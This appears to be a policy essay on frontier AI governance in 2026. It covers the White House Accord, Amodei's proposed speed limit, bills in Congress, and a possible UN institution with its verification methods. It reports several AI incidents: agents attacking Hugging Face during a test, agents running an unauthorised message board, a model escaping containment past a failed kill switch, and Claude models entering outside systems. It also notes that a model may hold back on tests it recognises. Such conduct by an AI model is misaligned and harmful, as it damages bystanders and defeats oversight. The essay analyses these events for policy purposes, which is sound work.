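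How much this proves depends on what the speaker stands to lose. A warning that a model is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would let developers do the necessary work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If so, his support for a coordinated slowdown is not against his interest. The argument is stronger for his admission that Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's. It is strongest for Coxon, who gave up his job and wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt". Coxon says executives and senior researchers play down in the press a fear they express in private.

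Coxon's case also shows that someone can accept Amodei's warning without accepting his remedy. Coxon shares Amodei's alarm but thinks Anthropic is behaving irresponsibly. A government can accept that the people building frontier AI are frightened, check their reports against outside investigations such as METR's, and choose a policy the companies would not have chosen. Altman at least said he wanted this. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *KI-topper til FN*, he told the Security Council that important decisions could not be made in San Francisco laboratories and that accountable governments must shape them. Amodei told the same meeting that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, which leaves the company to judge what is necessary.

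The Call's signatories accepted Amodei's warning but left out a coalition of democracies, export controls and any help with competition law, the parts of his programme that would most clearly benefit Anthropic. If this was regulatory capture, the company gained little from it. The more serious criticism is that the signatories also left out the limit on the pace of AI development. Amodei had asked governments to help restrain his own industry, and the 20 that signed the Call asked less of it than he had.

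Amodei's message did not persuade everyone. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said at the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with new global governance. Amodei has since turned to Congress. On 1 December, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

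## The White House Accord and the push for American legislation

Because most frontier developers are American, whether companies meet the Call's demands depends more on the US government than on any government that signed it. The United States is much better placed than the signatories to inspect a laboratory while a model is still in training. If Congress required testing before release, people in Norway and Kenya would benefit without any new law of their own. Otherwise, the signatories have to rely on the EU's market rules and the companies' goodwill. The Trump administration has so far also chosen to rely on the companies' goodwill.

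### Trump's answer to Amodei

President Trump rejected Amodei's warning within days. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, writes that after other technology executives endorsed the September essay, "Washington called it a hoax". By the end of the month, Basu was calling Amodei a "bogeyman" for Trump's political movement.

Trump's objection is mainly about growth and national power. According to Basu, he increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and on 29 September he vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. If AI is mainly a source of wealth and strength, any delay is a loss. Amodei had also written at length about AI's benefits, but he disagreed with Trump about whether developers could keep control of what they were building. American leadership does not settle that question,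 since the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a leading American company.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had disagreed with the essay, summarized the industry's case at the White House when he said, "Safety is how trust is earned." On this view, companies already have a commercial reason to be careful, because customers will abandon products they can't trust. This incentive works reasonably well for faults that customers notice, but less well when the victim is a bystander, as Hugging Face was in July, or when the problem stays inside the laboratory.

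### The Accord of 29 September

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Huang and Amodei. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that he thought the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

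Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, were not among the six. The text fills one page, with a second for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives a full account of the four layers of control that companies should establish:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
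- **An internal checking team.** A team inside the company confirms that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes the problems they find.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent party assesses whether the controls are working.
- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

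Trump told reporters that a board would oversee the safety of AI tools but did not say who would sit on it, according to TechSpot. He may have meant the board committees. If so, each company will have one made up of its own directors, and there will be no national board.

Banks and other large companies organise their risk management in much the same way. The main advantage is that people who didn't build a model check the work and can take problems to the directors. This might have made a difference at OpenAI, where staff learned of the agents' unauthorised message board in June and let the test continue. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people at OpenAI noticed the danger, but nobody above the executives was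 obliged to listen to them.

The wording on hacking also follows from recent events. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed an incident, so half of the companies promising to prevent this kind of behaviour had recently admitted to it.

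Companies still make most of the important decisions. TechSpot found no penalty for breaking the agreement and concluded that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Companies also decide what counts as adequate control, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls work as designed even if the design is too weak for the model.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Any of the six companies could abandon the Accord without breaking the law, whereas people governed by a constitution usually cannot waive its limits.

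Officials left open whether legislation would follow. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering this. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded less interested in legislation, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", though he also said at the meeting that with the president's help "we can win safely".

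### How the Accord compares with the Call

The Accord and the Call came out eight days apart and deal with many of the same subjects. Neither limits the pace of development.

| Subject | The Accord | The Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | "Mandatory pre-deployment testing" within companies' own safety protocols |
| Outside access | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls | "Qualified evaluators" with "sufficient access to assess risks" |
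| Reporting | To a committee of the company's own board | Shared reporting of serious safety incidents |
| Common standards | Companies meet regularly to write them | Governments and regional organisations develop them |
| Enforcement | None | None |

The Accord's approach to testing is better suited to incidents like the July attack because it covers training as well as deployment. However, the Accord asks companies to monitor their models without requiring the models to pass any particular test before release.

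The Call is stronger than the Accord on reporting. A board committee is part of the company, and the Accord does not require directors who learn of a dangerous incident to tell a government, the public or the victim. It would have given Hugging Face no additional right to hear from OpenAI in July.

Outside access is harder to compare because neither text specifies how much access a company must give. The Accord's auditor examines the company's controls, while the Call's evaluators examine risks. An auditor could examine controls by reading records and interviewing staff, without testing the model.

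The biggest practical difference between the Call and the Accord is who signed them. The Call's signatories ask companies to act, but no company signed it. The Accord was signed by the people who can give the orders at five of the leading frontier developers and their main chip supplier.

### The case for voluntary commitments

The best argument for the Accord is speed. Congress had passed no comparable law, and a bill that Trump opposed would have faced a veto. Without a voluntary agreement in September, there would probably have been no federal agreement at all. Companies can also revise their own practices faster than legislators can amend a statute, which matters because existing tests may be too easy for new models.

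Voluntary practice can also prepare the way for law. Nobody yet knows exactly what an embedded evaluator should see or how much a good audit costs, and a few companies trying both will learn more than a committee drafting rules from scratch. A public promise may also have some indirect legal weight. American regulators can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about its risks. Either route would be slow and uncertain, but a director who ignored an auditor's written warning would be in a worse position than one who never received a warning.

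The main argument against relying on such promises is that the companies have kept earlier ones unevenly. Several leading developers, for example, weakened their pledges to pause. The Accord provides no more ways to check compliance than those earlier promises did, and fewer than some, since the Seoul signatories agreed to publish their safety frameworks.

Competition makes this worse, because caution puts a company at a disadvantage and a careless rival can still put everybody at risk. According to Røise (2026), in *Ber amerikanske myndigheter bremse utviklingen*, Amodei argues in his November sequel that even if Anthropic and most other leading companies operate safely, one company that does not is enough to endanger the world. An agreement that any signatory can leave is therefore poorly suited to this problem.

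The Accord is useful as a minimum standard while Congress works on something stronger, but it becomes a problem if the administration treats it as a reason not to legislate. Basu says it makes self-regulation Washington's formal response to the recent failures.

### Five principles for a federal law

On 30 November Amodei proposed much stricter rules, setting out five principles for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. In Part 2 he compares the Accord to his September proposal for embedded evaluators, writing that it "advocated similar steps across the industry." This overstates the similarity, because an outside auditor need not have continuing, employee-like access.

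Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Most existing rules focus on products, but a model can go wrong or be stolen just as easily before its release, as Parekh (2026) summarises the reasoning in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Companies would also disclose serious incidents, sharing the sensitive details only with regulators or independent evaluators.

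**Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or government-licensed third parties would test frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or recall a finished model. He now also wants it to be able to stop an internal training run. He asks for a defined administrative process to prevent what he calls arbitrary, secretive decisions by officials. This safeguard matters under any government, perhaps especially one whose supporters already treat his company as an enemy.

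Embedded evaluators, the first step of the September plan, would become compulsory for every frontier company. This would answer the complaint that a company can dismiss its evaluators, though their independence would still depend on who chose and paid them.

Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI self-improvement would make a company wait after training a significantly more capable frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. He recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The wait is meant to interrupt the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. Amodei says models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but could do so in the near future.

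The effect depends on how often companies train new models. Suppose a company finishes one every three months. A 90-day wait would keep each model out of this research until its successor was almost ready, so the newest model would hardly ever help build the next one. A 14-day wait would keep it out for about 15% of those three months. During either wait, older models could keep working, so research would continue at its previous speed.

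Evaluators would struggle to police such a rule. They would have to decide when an improvement is "significant", and a company could avoid the wait by releasing many small upgrades to its own researchers. They would also have to separate safety research from capability research, even though a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may serve both.

**Pacing the frontier.** An agency would block the training or deployment of models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. In September Amodei had mentioned both thresholds and a cap on the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap slows careful and careless companies alike.

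Parekh points out that a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, while thresholds would not. He also argues that the thresholds and the power to stop training together amount to something close to "a license to train", a far-reaching idea that he thinks got too little attention. The comparison is apt, because a company would need the state's consent to build a model as well as to sell it, even when no disaster was imminent.

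Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He also says that companies that comply should remain liable in court for harm they cause. Both positions would work against Anthropic's interests, since most large companies would rather have one national rulebook that also protects them from lawsuits. This makes them better evidence of sincerity than the demand for embedded evaluators, which Anthropic already has.

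### What Anthropic has done voluntarily

Amodei published the principles together with a list of steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for Congress. One was to delay pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company will use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

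Anthropic is also holding back new frontier models from the public while it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. It has already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability leads. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. According to Parekh, Anthropic used its own models for much of the search and now keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters.

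Anthropic's version of the speed limit is much weaker than the one Amodei wants in law. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security teams can use it immediately. The Straits Times, which carried a Reuters report, links the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

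The shorter period is defensible, because a company that waited three months alone would fall behind rivals that did not wait. Constantin notes that a day before the essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest jump in its Gemini models. But if even Anthropic will not accept the limit it recommends, other companies are unlikely to accept it without a law.

Evidence that AI was accelerating AI research had meanwhile grown stronger. In the weeks before Part 2, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before with AI's help, although METR stresses in its own reports how uncertain such estimates are.

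Anthropic, which had listed its shares on the Nasdaq earlier in November, saw its share price rise by about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that shareholders either expected the delay to cost little or found it reassuring. The announcement also came at a useful time for Anthropic's reputation. Fortune's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which the company once counted as its closest ally.

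Embedded evaluators can in principle confirm most of these steps, including the delay and the 14-day wait, but they cannot make Anthropic keep them in place. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the measures experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could end them without breaking a promise.

### OpenAI's proposal

Hours after Part 2, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The essay presents human control as both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. In a commentary of the same title, Downes (2026) quotes the essay's two principles, that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart such systems become relative to people, and that companies should have to show their safeguards are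 sufficient before they pass each capability threshold.

The second principle is close to Amodei's last one. Altman and Brockman, according to Røise, also say that AI systems should not be able to create their successors without human involvement, and that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that takes control of the future from humanity. They want every AI company to make the same commitment.

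OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, a long-established score that falls as a language model gets better at predicting the next word. Amodei welcomed the idea. A shared measure would help rivals agree on a limit, but perplexity measures general ability, so it cannot show by itself whether a model can plan a cyberattack or whether its safeguards work.

Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh on the rule about safeguards, which could stop a model if somebody enforced it. But it is a reasonable complaint about "evolving" limits, because a limit doesn't constrain companies if they can raise it whenever they approach it.

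Enforcement is also the main difference from Part 2. Røise reads both essays as appeals to the American authorities, but Parekh finds no government role, waiting period or enforcement in OpenAI's. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) likewise describes a proposal for the laboratories to agree on limits among themselves. On that reading, OpenAI's plan has the same weakness as the Accord.

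OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after one of them escaped containment and its kill switch failed, according to a TechSpot headline that month. Altman and Brockman say the pause damaged their competitive position, and that they face major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow the same standards. Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing, but Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its own until it could "make confident safety decisions", though Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the time.

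### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, although members of both parties had been drafting one since at least the summer. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also stop states, for three years, from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

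Senators were working on a tougher text when Amodei's September essay came out. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, reports that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that companies were taking such steps. The text went further than the Call on enforcement and, like the June draft, would have overridden state AI laws.

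The essay and the alarm around it briefly raised hopes of a vote. Solender (2026), in the Axios article *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to take up their AI bill. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for action before the November elections "essentially shut".

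The parties and their allies disagree most persistently about state laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed another framework in October. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) accepted in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* that a federal law could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced the states' rules, because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Complying with many different laws is a burden, especially for small companies. But the argument has less force for Amodei's legislation, which would cover only a handful of very large developers that can afford the lawyers. A weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws could also leave the public less protected than before.

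The prospects for legislation changed when Democrats won both chambers in the elections. They will take control in January, and their plans include compulsory independent testing of advanced systems, according to a Reuters report relayed in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Voters would probably welcome a law of this kind. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. However, people who want guardrails in general may not support giving the government power to stop a training run.

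Pressure grew again in late November, when Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models could not be released safely. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. In *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, Mills (2026) collected senators' reactions. Mark Kelly asked for "independent examiners in these companies, now", which is close to Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators. Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year. Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development altogether, which Amodei opposes.

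Congress is nevertheless likely to wait. Sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican support. They will also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

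## The proposed international institution

An American law on frontier AI would not bind Chinese developers. The Call's third demand asks all UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The signatories gave no design for it, but each function has practical requirements, and older organisations for nuclear energy and aviation give some idea of how long these take to meet.

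### What each function would require

Setting standards is the easiest of the three. A useful standard for testing AI would specify the test, the tools a model may use, the number of attempts and the score that counts as dangerous. The institution would need technical staff, a quick way to revise the standard when the old test becomes too easy for new models, and a rule on whether members must adopt its standards. The drafters would have precedents to build on. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) points out that thresholds already play a key role in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, and CFG's *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* finds that international thresholds are important in other safety-critical industries.

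To verify compliance, inspectors need a specific promise to check, a legal right to enter buildings or receive data, and a way to protect trade secrets. No state has yet made an international promise about training frontier models that anyone could inspect, so states would have to agree on rules before verification could begin.

Convening states depends on the other two functions. States need a standard to know when to meet, and they need verification so that they don't have to rely on the developer's claims alone. Somebody must also have a duty to warn them.

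### The mechanisms that already exist

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is one of two AI bodies that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they may describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI. The United States opposed the panel and voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026.

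The panel can work quickly. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it published a brief on misaligned AI agents as the General Assembly opened in September, and the brief described the July attack on Hugging Face. But the panel's members depend on what companies and investigators choose to release, and they have no right to demand a developer's records or test its models.

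The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The General Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Participants discuss the panel's findings, and the two co-chairs write a summary. The Dialogue can't adopt binding rules, and it is poorly suited to handling emergencies because it meets only once a year.

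The network of AI safety institutes has more technical skill. Its ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. They have since run joint testing exercises, including one on AI agents, to find out why different teams get different results from the same model. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its testing is close to what a standard-setting body would do, but China is not a member, and the network itself has no legal power over any developer.

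Cooperation between institutes is also growing between pairs of countries. In November, Norway and Britain agreed to explore sharing methods for testing advanced AI. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the arrangement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

The UN's role may change with its leadership. António Guterres, who helped put AI on the UN's agenda, is stepping down after ten years as secretary-general. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical. A secretary-general can promote a new institution but needs member states to create and pay for it.

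### Two precedents: nuclear energy and civil aviation

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards for flying, is a less dramatic precedent.

| | IAEA | ICAO |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | President Eisenhower's speech to the UN, December 1953 | Conference in Chicago, November 1944 |
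| Founding treaty | IAEA Statute, in force July 1957 | Chicago Convention, in force April 1947 |
| From proposal to operation | About three and a half years | About two and a half years, with a provisional body from 1945 |
| Inspection rights | Inspectors visit nuclear sites under agreements with each state | None over airlines; auditors review how states supervise them |
| Response to a breach | The agency's board can report a state to the UN Security Council | Other states can refuse to recognise its certificates |

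The IAEA's inspections developed more slowly than its founding dates suggest. Its inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway. Most states had no duty to accept inspections of all their nuclear material until the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. Even then, inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the agency drew up a stronger agreement in 1997, which remains voluntary.

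The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) began without inspections and started compulsory audits of national authorities only in 1999, half a century after adopting its first standards. Its council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, and a state that does not follow one must notify the organisation of the difference. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but its standards have force because states must recognise each other's safety certificates if these meet the international minimum and may refuse those that do not. The airlines of a country that neglects safety may therefore be unable to land in important markets.

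The aviation model suits the Call's signatories better because they already control access to their own markets. They could agree to admit a frontier model only if a recognised evaluator had certified it, which would give developers a commercial reason to seek certification. This would not require American or Chinese consent. Its weakness is that it would not cover models before they are put on the market. Unlike an aircraft in a hangar, an unreleased model can pose a serious danger to people in other countries. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

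### Where the nuclear analogy fails

The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors check whether that much has gone missing. A similar check would not reveal whether someone had stolen an AI model, because a thief can copy the model's file and leave the original in place.

The line between civilian and dangerous uses is also much clearer for uranium than for AI. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to about 5%, while weapons need around 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference with instruments. An AI model that finds security flaws for a bank can also find them for criminals. Developers can also make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work, without new training that an inspector could notice.

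The politics differ too. Under the NPT, most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons, which most of them did not have and could live without. In return, they got help with peaceful nuclear energy and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. Frontier AI systems are commercial products as well as potential dangers, so a government that restrains its developers gives up income as well as military advantage. The developers are mostly private companies, and inspectors could examine them only if their governments passed laws to allow it.

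The speed of AI development may be the biggest problem. An enrichment plant takes years to build, which gives inspectors time to notice it. Leading AI companies are only months apart in capability, and if negotiations took as long as they did for the IAEA, several generations of models would come out before they ended.

### What inspectors could check

The analogy does hold in one respect, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. These chips are about as close as AI comes to enriched uranium. A rule could cover any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure in California's SB 53. One chip that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and achieves 40% of that in practice, would take about 7,900 years to reach that threshold. With 30,000 such chips, the run would take 96 days and draw around 40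 megawatts of electricity. Inspectors could look for such a site in sales records, power contracts and satellite images.

Counting chips does not show what they are used for. The same data centre could be used to train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Counting also becomes less useful as chips improve and developers need fewer of them for the same result, or if developers spread the work over several smaller sites.

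To check a training run, inspectors could ask the developer to save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data used in between. The developer would give them a digital fingerprint of each copy, which would reveal any later change. Inspectors would then pick intervals at random, repeat the training and compare the results. If a developer had falsified 5% of the intervals and inspectors repeated 50 of them, they would have a 92% chance of choosing at least one falsified interval. They would not need to repeat the whole run, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But this method works only for runs that the developer has declared, so inspectors would still need the chip count to find out whether there are others.

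Test results are the hardest to interpret. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails may have had poor tools or instructions, or may have recognised the test and held back. A test can therefore provide much stronger evidence that a model has crossed a threshold than that it has not. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the company uses the model they tested, which they could do with a digital fingerprint.

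Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features built into chips, and two rely on monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The approaches overlap so that another may still catch a state that defeats one. But the researchers warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, and that the system would need safeguards against abuse.

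Another risk of inspection is that a team that sees enough to verify a training run may learn enough to help a competitor copy it. Anthropic has already withheld much of what METR saw for this reason, even though METR is an American organisation that the company had invited. Anthropic would presumably be more guarded with inspectors from a rival power.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose the institution exists and its members have agreed on a threshold for cyberattacks. A model crosses the threshold if it takes control of a realistic copy of a company's computer network, without human help, in at least half of its attempts. An American developer runs the test on its newest model, which it has not yet released.

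1. **Detection.** The developer's own staff see the result first. The model succeeds in five attempts out of ten, which may be luck. A model with a true success rate of 40% would score five or more about 37% of the time. With 100 attempts, it would reach 50 successes less than 3% of the time, so the standard has to fix the number of attempts. If embedded evaluators work at the company, they can see the result too. Otherwise nobody outside knows.
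2. **Notification.** The company tells the American government, which tells the institution. Either could delay. The company wants to release its product, and the government may see a model that breaks into networks as an asset for its intelligence agencies. Under SB 53, a test score alone would probably not count as a critical safety incident, though California would receive a summary of the company's risk assessments later.
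3. **Confirmation.** Experts from the institution, or from a national institute that it trusts, repeat the test on the developer's premises. If the company refuses them entry, only the American government can compel it, and only if American law allows.
4. **The meeting.** The institution calls its members together. A small council could meet within days, while a meeting of all 193 UN members would take longer and would be more likely to leak. Members need enough detail to protect hospitals, banks and power grids, but the same detail could help attackers.
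5. **The response.** Under the Call's wording, the assembled states cannot require anything. They can ask the developer to delay the release and give security teams early access to the model, so that they can repair the weaknesses it finds. The European Commission could restrict the model in the EU under the AI Act, but only once the company offers it there. The UN Security Council can adopt binding measures, which the United States could veto.

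The meeting would still be worth holding. A few weeks' warning would let defenders fix flaws they might otherwise discover from an attack, and the meeting would make it harder for the company to release the model quietly.

The outcome is worse if the developer has already published the model's weights. Thousands of people may have downloaded them by the time anyone confirms the result, and no government can recall the copies. At that point, states could only organise their defences. The duty to test and notify would therefore have to apply before an open-weight model is published.

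### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Two days after the Call appeared, the Security Council discussed frontier AI at a meeting chaired by France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. The Center on International Cooperation calls it the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

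Amodei spoke by video link, as The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) had announced. He warned that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He asked for common testing standards and a way to verify commitments, which are quite similar to the functions of the Call's institution. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted states to notify each other of AI incidents significant to global security. He presented the ban on AI-made biological weapons as an example of a narrow agreement that every country could support.

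This approach was more universal than the one in his September essay, in which democracies coordinate first. The two are compatible, since rivals can share an interest in preventing biological attacks while competing in other areas. But he did not ask the Council for a limit on the pace of AI development in all states, at least in the accounts of his three proposals.

The other speakers added details that the Call lacks. Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licensing frontier AI. Altman wanted secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share information about new threats. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full records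 of what their agents do, which would have helped his own staff in July. He also warned against fear-based narratives and said power over AI should not rest with a few companies or countries.

Governments disagreed about who should govern AI. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) reports that Barrot said AI capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. This is closer to pacing than anything in the Call. He also urged states to write rules together within the UN. Russia's representative accepted the need for human control but said each state should decide on it for itself, and Kratsios, for the United States, rejected global governance.

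Russia and the United States can both veto a binding resolution, so the Security Council is unlikely to create the institution. But the Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree. In 2004 it required every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, seven months after President George W. Bush proposed a resolution. It could conceivably impose a similar duty to stop people from using AI to build biological weapons, because this would not require any great power to restrain its own developers.

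### China's position and the hotline with Washington

China supports international governance of AI but objects to the form Amodei prefers. At the Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, condemned exclusive "small circles" in technology and pressure on countries to take sides. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports him saying that such practices would slow technical progress, harm smaller countries and split the world into incompatible standards. He also said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. Chinese state media had already accused the American executives of using safety warnings to protect their market position.

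Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a stronger voice for developing countries. He also called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on 14 September China released version 3.0 of its domestic guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not include DeepSeek or Moonshot among the four invited speakers, so the Council seems to have heard only from Western developers.

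China has also set up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. By September 2026, Fu was describing the Shanghai-based body as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. It took less than half as long to set up as the IAEA. Fu's invitation for more countries to join fits awkwardly with his insistence on the UN, since China would have more influence over a body in Shanghai than over one in New York or Geneva. Some governments may also see it as another small circle, centred on China.

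There is good reason to take China's support for UN oversight seriously, but Fu's proposals, as reported, would not let foreign inspectors into a Chinese laboratory. They concern shared rules, access to technology and a larger role for poorer countries. A government also risks little by calling for global governance while the United States is certain to block it.

The two powers have nevertheless agreed on steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September during a Chinese state visit. Amodei welcomed the agreement in his November sequel. The Center on International Cooperation calls the deal narrow, which is probably why both sides could accept it. Each can use a warning about a runaway agent without admitting inspectors or slowing its own companies.

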